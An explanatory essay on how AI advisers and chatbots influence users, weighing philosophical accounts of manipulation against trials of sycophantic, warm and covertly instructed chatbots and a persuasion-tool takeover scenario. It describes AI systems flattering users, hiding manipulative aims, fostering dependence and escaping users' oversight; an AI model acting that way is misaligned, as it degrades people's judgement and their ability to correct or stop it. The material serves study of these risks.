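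A stricter definition of "agent" can exclude thermostats. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets three minimum conditions: a measurable and lasting effect on the environment, pursuit of objectives through plans with several steps, and a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. These conditions exclude basic chatbots as simple mappings from input to output. The definition may be sensible, but it is a poor guide to which systems need oversight, because a chatbot without memory or plans can still have a lasting effect on Ruth, who remembers its answers.

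MacDermott and colleagues instead treat agency as a matter of degree, with several dimensions. These include how many options a system has, how much it influences, how quickly and effectively it adapts, how consistently it pursues a goal and whether it tries to preserve itself. They describe GPS navigation, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, as somewhat goal-directed but with no drive for self-preservation. It would then have a little agency, which seems harmless. For Ruth's adviser, the most important dimension is how well it adapts to her resistance.

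### Ruth and her adviser as one agent

So far we have applied these tests to the adviser alone, but it does little without Ruth. It proposes a plan, and she carries it out. If the recommended fund closes, the adviser finds another and she buys that instead. Together they adapt to such changes, so the pair can pass the causal test even if the adviser alone would fail.

*Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* divides agency into goals, planning, awareness of the situation and the ability to carry out plans. Different parties can supply these parts, as when a company hires management consultants. In Karnofsky's design, the user supplies the goals, the tool makes the plan, and the user acts on it.

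If the adviser's answers gradually come to set Ruth's goals, she contributes little more than the action. The pair is an agent both before and after this change, so knowing that it is an agent doesn't tell us who is directing it.

Kenton and colleagues found a version of this problem in an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but can learn them only by watching the human act. The robot and the human have the same objective. The researchers' method correctly identifies which decisions respond to which consequences, but then assigns all the decisions to a single agent. They regard this as an error to fix in later work.

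They also point out that the result depends on which variables a researcher includes. If a model leaves out a decision but includes its effects, the method may label those effects as decisions. Someone who studied only Ruth's requests and trades, with no data on the adviser's contribution, could conclude that she was making all the decisions.

Varying what each of them contributes is a better way to see who directs the pair. In the earlier example, Ruth moves halfway to the adviser's figure each time she asks. After three consultations, her starting point has a weight of 12.5% (0.5³) in her figure, and the adviser's recommendation has the other 87.5%.

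| Ruth's starting share in stocks | Adviser's recommendation | Share after three consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 75% |
| 60% | 80% | 77.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 57.5% |

By the third consultation, changing Ruth's original allocation by 20 points moves the result by 2.5 points, while changing the recommendation by the same amount moves it by 17.5. The adviser therefore has seven times as much influence on the result as her original allocation, although she made every request and every trade. This can happen even if the adviser has no goal and recommends 80% to everyone.

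This doesn't prove that Ruth has lost control. She might have moved towards 80% because the adviser explained something she hadn't understood, and she might have refused a recommendation of 100%. A researcher would also need to test these possibilities, for example by giving her a clearly bad recommendation and seeing whether she still moved halfway.

### Persuasion tools without agency

Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point on a much larger scale in an essay he wrote while at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He described "persuasion tools", systems that help make people believe a chosen message, including news feeds, chatbots, software that finds the wording most likely to spread, and "coaches" that suggest what to say to a particular person. Someone else can choose the message and decide how to use the tool, so the tool needs no goals of its own.

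In one of his scenarios, some people build a persuasion tool and, as a joke, set it to persuade people to make as many paperclips as possible. They try it on themselves and come to care about paperclips, so they keep using the tool and improving it to make sure they never stop caring. They recruit more people and set about taking over the world. Humans do all the planning and fighting, and the AI only persuades.

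Kokotajlo considered this extremely unrealistic. He thought people were much more likely to use such tools to strengthen their commitment to ideologies they already held. He also expected persuasion to improve gradually and defences to improve with it, so the overall damage to people's ability to reason together would be modest. But he thought even modest damage could matter a great deal, because it would make societies worse at noticing and solving other problems, including dangers from AI.

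In the paperclip story, humans still initiate every use of the tool. It could act only on request and be as unable to adapt as the printed almanac, and its users can stop whenever they like. But the decisions to keep using and improving it come from people it has already persuaded, so those decisions are very weak evidence that the tool is safe.

Kokotajlo's title called this "AI takeover without AGI or agency". One reader questioned the phrase because the essay seemed to be about a risk factor or a way for some people to gain power over others, and asked why a system without goals would want to take over. Kokotajlo agreed that the phrase was a mistake, though he still thought the paperclip case could count as an odd kind of AI takeover. In that case the tool doesn't want anything, but its users lose their ability to oversee it because they now judge it by the values it gave them.

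## Telling information from manipulation

The paperclip enthusiasts in Kokotajlo's story judge their tool by values that it gave them. Similarly, a student who finishes a statistics course judges it partly by standards of evidence that she learned there, and nobody thinks the lecturer has wronged her. Every useful answer changes the person who reads it, so a change in Ruth's beliefs or wants doesn't show that her adviser has manipulated her.

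The difference matters most when an answer bears on whether she keeps asking. Suppose Ruth asks the adviser whether she should stop using it. It might give any of these replies:

- **A fair comparison.** The adviser sets out what she would save by stopping, what she might miss, and how she could manage with one index fund and a yearly look at her statement.
- **Selected facts.** It tells her, truthfully, that people who keep using it hold more diversified funds. It leaves out that her own fund is already diversified and needs little attention.
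- **A scare story.** It describes a woman who gave up her adviser and lost half her savings in a crash, and asks whether Ruth could live with that.
- **Flattery.** It tells Ruth that she has become an unusually thoughtful investor and that it would be a shame to stop now. Nobody designed this reply, which came out of training on users' ratings. It is sincere in the thin sense that the adviser would praise her just as warmly to anyone else who asked.

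Few people would object to the fair comparison, but most would feel uneasy about at least one of the others. Philosophers disagree about which of those count as manipulation.

### Influence that stays out of sight

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator sets out to affect someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides, in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Persuasion and coercion happen in the open. Persuasion offers her reasons she can evaluate, and coercion leaves her only one acceptable option.

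Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum recount in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that when Uber drivers tried to log off, the app might show them the message "you're $10 away from making $330!" A driver could check the sum, but she was less likely to realise that the target was arbitrary and that the message exploited people's tendency to keep going until they reach a goal.

The selected facts would count as manipulation for the same reason, if someone chose them to keep Ruth as a customer and relied on her to mistake them for the whole picture. It wouldn't matter that they were true. Susser and colleagues imagine a martini lover who means to spend the evening drinking, although she agrees that she shouldn't. Her friends secretly arrange for her to come across accurate articles about alcohol and weight gain, and she decides not to drink. They hold that her friends have manipulated her, even though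 she reasoned well and made what she herself considers the better choice. She thought the decision was her own and would feel played if she found out. (They allow that a greater benefit can justify manipulation.)

The scare story is harder to classify. If Ruth can see that the adviser is trying to frighten her into staying, the influence isn't hidden, and Susser and colleagues accept that this rules out manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. If she can't resist it, it has coerced her, and if she could resist but doesn't, bad reasons have persuaded her.

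Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, thinks this misses too much manipulation. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and does her best to ignore the adverts, but still starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Both cases look like manipulation, even though both women are aware of the influence.

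Klenk also objects that the definition puts the responsibility on the person being manipulated. If manipulation has to stay hidden, the adviser manipulated Ruth only if she didn't see through it, and a lucky guess on her part would clear the adviser. The obvious remedy would then be to train users to be more alert, which leaves manipulators free to carry on. Defining manipulation as *attempted* concealment would avoid this problem, but it would still not cover the father, who isn't trying to conceal anything.

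### Reason, pressure and trickery

The philosopher Robert Noggle distinguishes three other kinds of account, which locate the fault in what the influence does to someone's thinking or choices.

One account is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal messages do. This fits the scare story if Ruth stays because she is frightened, without considering how likely such a loss is. It could also fit the flattery, whether or not anyone intended it, since a compliment is no reason to keep an adviser. But the account is harder to apply to the selected facts, because Ruth can reason well from what she has and still reach the wrong conclusion. Similarly, a politician who puts biblical references in his speeches, hoping religious voters will conclude he is like them, relies on their ability to reason.

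Another view is that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists threats to sulk or withdraw friendship as manipulative tactics. A companion chatbot whose replies turned cold whenever its user mentioned leaving would fit this description. Ruth's adviser imposes no such penalty in any of its four replies, though the scare story comes close.

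In his own early account, Noggle treats manipulation as trickery. Ideally, a person's beliefs are true, her desires are for things she has reason to want, and her emotions suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move one of these away from its ideal. The account works well for fear. An alarming story about a crash might give Ruth the right amount of fear if she were about to put all her savings into one company, but it would give too much to someone with a diversified fund who only wants to close a chat window.

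It is less clear whose ideals should count. Noggle used the influencer's own, so someone who sincerely believes in the bad advice they give isn't manipulating anyone. By that standard, the human advisers who recommend expensive funds and buy them for themselves would not be manipulators. The philosopher Anne Barnhill instead uses what is objectively in the target's interest, so by her standard they could be. On Noggle's version, the flattery clearly isn't trickery, because nobody is trying to make Ruth's beliefs or feelings worse. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account as the most influential account of manipulation, but rejects it.

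### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if two conditions hold:

1. He aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. He disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A speaker manipulates a listener if he would have used the same method even if it had shown her no reasons. The father would have kept talking about his fear whether or not it helped his daughter assess New York, so he is manipulating her, even though he does it openly. The scare story and the selected facts are also manipulative if the company chose them because they keep customers.

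The account covers much of ordinary life, including most selling and much of what parents say to small children. Klenk accepts this, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. The account might even cover the fair comparison. Suppose the company shows it only because customers who see it tend to stay, and would switch to the scare story if that kept more of them. The company would then be acting manipulatively while giving Ruth exactly what she needs to decide. Klenk can accept this too, because he defines manipulative action but leaves open what it takes for someone to *be* manipulated. But Ruth needs to know the state of her own judgement, and the company's motives are only indirect evidence of that.

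### Replies that nobody intended

The flattery is hard to classify under any account of manipulation that requires an intention. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) gives a simpler example. A designer who wants a "good" website sets up an automated test that shows different versions to different visitors and keeps whichever sells most. The winner may be a page that tricks people into buying. Many would call that page manipulative, even though the designer never intended to trick anyone and the software only compared sales.

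Computer scientists have tried to describe manipulation by AI without assuming a humanlike mind. They use four dimensions:

- **Incentive:** whether the system's objective rewards changing the person.
- **Intent:** whether the system behaves as if it were choosing its outputs for that effect.
- **Covertness:** whether the person is unaware of the influence or how it works.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves the person worse off.

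Under one definition built from these, a system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Harm isn't required, so secretly steering Ruth towards a better pension would count.

The distinction depends largely on intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the first three dimensions to interpret the EU's ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques. It adopts a definition under which a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident. If the adviser praised all its users equally, regardless of what they asked, the praise might be a verbal habit. But if it praised them mainly when they talked about leaving, and less when praise put them off, the pattern would be hard to explain without mentioning the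 effect of the praise on users. Like the tests of agency, the definition has difficulty with frozen chatbots, because training can leave such a pattern in a system that no longer adapts.

The accounts give these verdicts on the four replies:

| Account | Fair comparison | Selected facts | Scare story | Undesigned flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if someone chose them to steer her | Only if she can't see what it is doing | No, for lack of intention |
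| Bypassing reason | No | Doubtful, since she reasons from them | Yes, if fear replaces thought | Yes, if it replaces thought |
| Pressure | No | No | Borderline | No |
| Trickery | No | Yes, if meant to mislead | Yes, if meant to cause excessive fear | No |
| Carelessness | Only if chosen regardless of her reasons | Yes, if chosen regardless of her reasons | Yes, if chosen regardless of her reasons | Perhaps the company, for not checking what its training rewarded |
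| As-if intent, incentive and covertness | No | Yes, if the pattern is systematic | Yes, if systematic and covert | Yes, if systematic and covert |

In 2021, Klenk raised the broader possibility that machines can't influence people without manipulating them. Most intelligent machines at the time couldn't represent cause and effect, let alone reasons, so he doubted that they could aim to reveal reasons. Current chatbots can set out the reasons for and against a decision at length, which weakens that premise. But a chatbot can produce good reasons because they earn high ratings, and Klenk's test would then depend on what the chatbot would have written if something else had earned high ratings.

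Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. That seems sensible for the flattery. People forgive a friend's clumsy compliment partly because they know the friend, but Ruth can't tell whether the adviser's compliment is a habit or a strategy to keep her as a user. The same training may also have produced that compliment for millions of other users.

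### Would it survive disclosure?

Because intentions are so hard to establish, a test that Ruth could apply herself is appealing. The hidden-influence account suggests one possibility. Ruth would learn how the reply came about and what it was meant to achieve, then consider whether it still moves her.

The fair comparison would probably pass, because its arguments are just as good once she knows where they came from. The selected facts would persuade her much less if she also learned what the adviser had left out, and the flattery would probably persuade her somewhat less if she learned that training on ratings had produced it.

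But an influence that survives disclosure may still be manipulation. The baby adverts still influenced someone who could have designed them, and Ruth might go on picturing the woman in the scare story after learning why the adviser told it.

Disclosure can also destroy a good influence. If the martini lover discovered her friends' plot, she might order a drink out of annoyance, even though the articles were accurate and still applied to her. If Ruth learned that the company profits when she buys a certain fund, she might reject it even if it was the cheapest available. Knowing the motive would give her a reason to check the advice, but she couldn't tell from the motive alone whether the advice was wrong.

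### Would she endorse it afterwards?

Another test is to ask Ruth later whether she approves of how the adviser influenced her. The philosopher Allen Wood uses a similar idea in a passage that Susser and colleagues quote. He writes that manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people "would critically endorse" if they considered the matter lucidly and without error.

It helps to ask people separately about their decision and the method used to influence it. The martini lover approves of having stayed sober but might well object to the plot. Ruth might be glad she kept the adviser and still resent the scare story. A company that asked only whether she was happy with her decision would miss her complaint.

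But manipulation can produce the approval. One tactic in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list is to make someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice. If it works on Ruth, she will conclude that she was right to rely on the adviser because she would only have made mistakes on her own. Her endorsement would be sincere, and it would be warmer the more thoroughly the tactic had worked. Influenced Bob, who wants to keep seeing conspiracy content, would also pass the test.

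Wood's conditions are meant to exclude this, since a person isn't considering the matter lucidly if someone has talked her out of trusting herself. But nobody can interview the lucid Ruth, so someone has to guess what she would say. That guess depends on which of her changes count as learning, which couldn't be determined with scoring rules either. Asking her in advance what kinds of influence she would accept avoids this circularity, but she would have to judge methods she hasn't encountered yet, and she may later have good reasons to change her mind.

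### Whether a good reason would still move her

To act as a check, Ruth needs to remain responsive to good reasons to stop or redirect the adviser, but she doesn't need a settled definition of manipulation. If the advice became worse, she would have to be able to find out, give the change proper weight and act on it.

She must also be able to tell this situation from one in which the adviser is doing well. A user who drops every adviser at the first doubt will drop the harmful ones, but her decisions carry no information about which those are. A rough measure of responsiveness is therefore

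P(she stops, given good reason to) − P(she stops, given no good reason to)

The first two rows below use the invented stopping rates from the earlier example of harmful and harmless systems, and the third adds a user who distrusts everything:

| User | Stops with good reason | Stops without good reason | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Steered | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
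| Distrustful | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

By this measure, warning Ruth so often that she trusts nothing would do as much damage as lulling her.

Influence can fail this test without being manipulation on any of the accounts. Suppose Ruth's adviser gives her only fair comparisons for five years. It explains its reasoning, admits uncertainty and discloses what the company earns. She approves of this, and would still approve if she looked into it. But because the answers are good, she gradually stops using her other sources, as in the earlier example of the bad recommendations. Then an update introduces an error in how the adviser compares fees. Ruth now has a good reason to stop using the adviser, but nothing in her life is likely to alert her to it.

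Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, describe a similar pattern in chatbots that address users in a caring tone. In the cases that concern them, each reply was warm and appropriate, but the cumulative effect of many replies harmed the person's beliefs, attachments and ability to act. One risk is that users gradually leave more decisions to the system as reliance weakens their judgement. The researchers doubt that a less emotional style would prevent this, because a chatbot that neutrally offers "some options" could do the same harm as a sympathetic one if it is always available. They make an ethical argument and don't measure how often this happens. They also note that companion chatbots have helped isolated people, including some with suicidal thoughts, so withdrawing the support could also do harm.

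Manipulation can also leave someone *more* responsive. Suppose the company secretly works out when Ruth is most suggestible and uses that moment to get her to compare the adviser's figures with her bank statement. Susser and colleagues could reasonably call this manipulation, since it is hidden and exploits a weakness, but it would make her better at catching the fee error.

Someone has to decide what counts as a good reason, and Ruth is poorly placed to do it if her standards come from the adviser. But some errors, such as a wrong fee, a contradiction or a recommendation that breaks a limit she set herself, are reasons to object under almost any standards. A researcher could plant such errors to test whether she still catches them, though this wouldn't settle whether her move from 5 to 7 on the risk scale was itself a reason to worry.

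### Sorting hidden aims from harmful ones

Researchers have begun to use these ideas in experiments on people who ask chatbots for advice. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a taxonomy called PUPPET, which separates two questions that people treat as one in everyday talk about manipulation.

One question is whether something is manipulation. PUPPET looks at how far the system hides its aim, whether it exploits emotional, social or cognitive weaknesses, and whether it tailors the influence to the individual. A separate question is whether the manipulation is wrong, which depends on whom it benefits, how vulnerable the user is, how easily she could reverse the decision, and how much power the other side has. The martini lover's friends would be manipulating her, but their manipulation might not be wrong.

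Under PUPPET, an influence can count as manipulation without having every listed feature. Cardiff University's post criticises definitions like this as laundry lists. If two cases of manipulation need not have any features in common, it is unclear why they belong together or what a designer should do to avoid both. This is a fair objection to PUPPET as a philosophical theory, but it matters less for an experiment, where researchers can vary one feature at a time.

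Shen and colleagues did this with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, a benevolent one or none, and in each case it either used a profile of the person or didn't. One harmful aim was to make people more dependent on the chatbot, and another was commercial. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For people who asked about investing, the statement was that investing more is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

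The researchers then tried four existing automated methods for judging manipulation or persuasion in text, but their scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models that predicted the movement directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, though some consistently overestimated or underestimated it. This is a problem for any safeguard that works by spotting suspicious phrases, because it may flag an obvious guilt trip that has no effect and miss a plain sentence that changes someone's mind without any recognisable tactic.

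### Exposing the tactics during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) in effect ran the disclosure test on real people. Its interface, DISARM, interrupts after the chatbot's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it labels suspect replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. The user can open a labelled reply to see the suspect phrase, the name of the tactic, how it may be affecting her and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary of the whole conversation, laid out like a nutrition label, stays in the corner of the screen.

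In the trial, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot that had secret instructions to push them towards something harmful. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. Of the 488, 238 had DISARM. People without it moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

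That is a large effect for a few labels and explanations, and it supports the view that much of this influence depended on being hidden. The remaining 3.3 points don't measure how much influence can survive disclosure, because the chatbot had already replied three times before the first warning. People who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may also be reluctant to report that it changed their minds.

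The warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, their intention to act on its advice by 0.52, and the shift in their beliefs by 0.50. The most troubling result for anyone who hopes to rely on endorsement is that people in both groups became about 11 points more confident in their final answers, even though the warnings had, on average, largely protected one group from the chatbot's influence.

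Warnings usually did not lead people to confront the chatbot either. The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from people who had DISARM. About 40% contained no pushback, 28% disputed what the chatbot had said, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. People who pushed back less tended to shift more, though this may only mean that people who are hard to persuade also argue more.

For oversight, the trial covers only half of the measure, because every participant had a manipulative adviser. It shows that warnings helped people resist bad advice, but not whether people given the same warnings would still have accepted good advice from an honest adviser. It also can't show whether anyone would have stopped talking to the adviser, because participants had to send at least seven messages. Smith and colleagues worry that a protective interface could reassure people that it is safe to keep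 talking to a manipulative system, and suggest that it should sometimes direct users to another source or encourage them to leave.

The largest obstacle to using DISARM outside a laboratory is knowing what to disclose. In the trial, the chatbot planned each tactic before writing its reply, and the interface read the plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies without seeing the plans, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. A company with a secret agenda is unlikely to hand over its chatbot's plans, and there may be no plan behind the flattery that Ruth received.

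## What experiments show about users' wants, requests and judgements

Researchers can measure a chatbot's influence without seeing its plans. They randomly assign people different versions of the chatbot, then compare what those people want, ask for and decide. Several teams have now done this over three to eight weeks, long enough for early answers to affect many later requests.

In some of these trials, the researchers instructed the chatbot to change people's minds. In others, they varied only how warm or agreeable it was, or what people discussed with it, and any change in the users was a side effect. Ruth's adviser could influence her in either way.

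### The wish to continue

Psychologists distinguish *liking* something, meaning the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, meaning the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but sometimes people keep wanting an experience that they like less and less. If that happens with chatbots, people could keep making requests after the answers had stopped pleasing them, and a new request would not always show that the person valued the last answer.

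In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend, for example by joking, expressing emotion, claiming to have had experiences and taking an interest in the user. They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. Adding the vector at full strength (+1) gave the warmest chatbot, subtracting it (−1) gave the coldest, and 0 left the underlying model, Llama-3.1-70B, unchanged. The vector gave the researchers finer control than a written instruction to be warm, and users couldn't easily talk the chatbot out of its effect.

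After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by about 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the cold ones had risen at a similar rate. On average, people found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones.

Attachment, by contrast, grew. Every week the researchers asked people how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Scores rose in every group, by roughly 2 points a week, and faster the warmer the chatbot was. Over the month, people with a warm version scored about 6 points higher than people with a cold one. Much of the rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access, so part of it may be ordinary regret at an ending. People also came to feel less understood by the chatbot,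 which isn't what one would expect of a deepening friendship.

At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version scored 5.8 points higher on a question about seeking AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. People who had discussed emotional matters scored 7.5 points higher than those who had discussed politics. In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the same question a month later. The warm versions made no detectable difference to their answers.

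These averages hide a good deal of variation. When Kirk and colleagues sorted people by how their own answers changed over the month, they found four groups:

| | Wanted the chatbot more | Did not want it more |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more | 45% | 14% |
| Liked it less | 23% | 18% |

Nearly half of participants liked the AI more and wanted it more, so many of them may have found something they enjoy. The worrying group is the 23% who wanted it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person joins that group. If the warm version also discusses emotional topics instead of politics, the estimate is one more person for every 11.

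Most of the effects peaked when warmth was set to about +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and placed the typical 2025 model at about +0.28, not far below the peak. Training on ratings could push models toward the peak, especially if the ratings come from first conversations, when warmth appeals most.

### Turning to the chatbot instead of other people

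Someone who wants to talk to a chatbot more may also want to talk to other people less, and Ruth needs other people as a check on her adviser. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human, and they could choose both.

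| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People who discussed non-personal topics with ChatGPT every day hardly changed their preferences, so daily contact alone made little difference. Preferences did change when people talked about their lives, although nobody had instructed ChatGPT to draw them away from their friends. Most people still said they would choose a human. The trial recorded only what people said they would choose, so they may not have changed whom they actually talked to.

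In two shorter experiments by the same team, people spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The counts in the paper suggest that most of this difference came from people who liked the idea of talking to a person more after doing so. In the group that talked to a stranger, the share preferring an AI fell from about 62% before the conversation to 45.5% after it. In the group that talked to the AI, the share barely changed from about 68% beforehand. The wording of the question also changed slightly between the two times it was asked.

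Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that people tend to choose again whatever they have just experienced. It could keep Ruth returning to the adviser, but it could also help her, because talking to her sister might make her more willing to consult her sister again. The adviser is easier to reach, though, because it is always available.

An agreeable chatbot may also make those conversations seem less necessary. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 592 people to discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed their views, or a neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem.

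The team then ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Some had no chatbot, and the others had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where approval could do harm. People in the neutral group were more inclined to take personal problems to friends and family than to the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, that gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with real-life social contact, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

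These effects are small, and people in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as people in the neutral group did. Similarly, Ruth might see her sister as often as before but mention her savings less. She would lose one source of disagreement even though the adviser never discouraged her from talking to anyone.

Offering people a choice of chatbot may not solve this. In a further experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

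### What people ask for

The next step in the loop is the request itself. Ruth can ask the adviser for a verdict, or ask for help in reaching her own. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, classify requests about personal matters in this way. They call asking for a verdict "oracle" use, after the oracle at Delphi, so their term refers to how people treat a chatbot and not to what the chatbot is able to do. Their scheme covers four tasks, and Ruth's versions might look like this:

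| Task | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help with her own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding herself or others | Why do I keep putting off selling this fund? | What are common reasons for putting off a sale? |
| Judging right and wrong | Was I unfair to refuse my brother a loan? | How might different people see that refusal? |
| Choosing what to do | Which fund should I buy? | What are my options, and what would each cost? |
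| Expressing herself | Write my reply to my brother. | Make my draft reply more polite. |

Ruth initiates all eight requests. But when she asks which fund to buy, she leaves the choice to the adviser and can only reject it, whereas when she asks for her options, she still has to compare them.

Cheng and colleagues used a language model to label 95,405 messages from 1,015 people in a three-week trial of sycophantic, challenging and balanced chatbots, apparently the trial run by Ibrahim and colleagues. Requests for a verdict made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. People were assigned chatbots at random, so this is good evidence that a chatbot's behaviour affects what people ask it. But the effect was small. Each person sent about 94 messages, so a difference of one percentage point is roughly one extra request per person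 in three weeks.

The challenging chatbot had the same effect as the sycophantic one, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a chatbot that supports or opposes the user prompts her to ask whether it is on her side. If so, an adviser that argued with Ruth would not necessarily encourage her to think for herself.

The groups also showed no difference in how their requests changed over time (p = 0.990). If each answer had made people a little more likely to ask for a verdict in the next conversation, the gap between the groups should have grown. A simpler reading is that people were responding to the current conversation. But the trial wasn't well suited to finding a slow change, because it lasted three weeks, people chose from a set list of topics, and the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

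Cheng and colleagues analysed 140,834 messages that 52 people had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Among messages about personal matters, the odds that a given person was asking for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. People also sent about twice as many messages each year. This pattern would be expected if answers gradually encouraged people to hand over their decisions, but the study had no comparison group. The chatbots also improved a great deal over those years, so people may have asked for more verdicts because the verdicts had become more useful. As a share of *all* messages, requests for a verdict did not clearly rise, partly because people asked the chatbots to write fewer personal messages for them. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the overall share of verdict requests did not change significantly between April 2023 and May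 2024.

Some of the tendency to ask a chatbot for verdicts may exist before it has said much. In another experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they had not yet made. Half knew they were talking to an AI, and the others thought their AI partner was a person. Requests for a verdict made up 20.0% of messages to the partner labelled as an AI and 11.1% of messages to the one labelled as human. The two partners had different instructions, so their behaviour may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that people already have ideas about what an AI is for.

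People were also poor judges of their own requests. Before they saw an analysis of their messages, only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the type of request they made most often. As a group, they thought that asking for different perspectives on a moral question was their second most common type of request, but it was the second least common. They may have understood the categories differently from the researchers, although nearly all later accepted the analysis as accurate. Someone who mostly asks for decisions but thinks she asks for perspectives is unlikely to notice if the balance shifts further.

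### Judgements in ordinary use

Trials can show that a chatbot changed people, but not how often serious problems occur in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such problems in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. (Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone would have believed or done otherwise, so they mostly measured the *potential* for these outcomes. A language model rated this potential in each relevant conversation, from "none" to "severe".

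Severe potential for distorted beliefs, for example when the chatbot confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two problems was rarer. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those on software. At that 0.076% rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

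The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting someone. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message the chatbot had written, and then regretted it. The true figures are probably higher, since someone who regrets an action a month later has little reason to return to the same conversation and say so.

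In the conversations with moderate or severe potential, users usually asked for the kind of response they received. They asked whether they were right, whether a partner was manipulative or what they should say next. In the cases involving beliefs, a typical user described a suspicion, received confirmation and came back with a larger suspicion. Most of these conversations escalated. The user started every step, but each request built on the previous answer, so human initiation did not interrupt the process.

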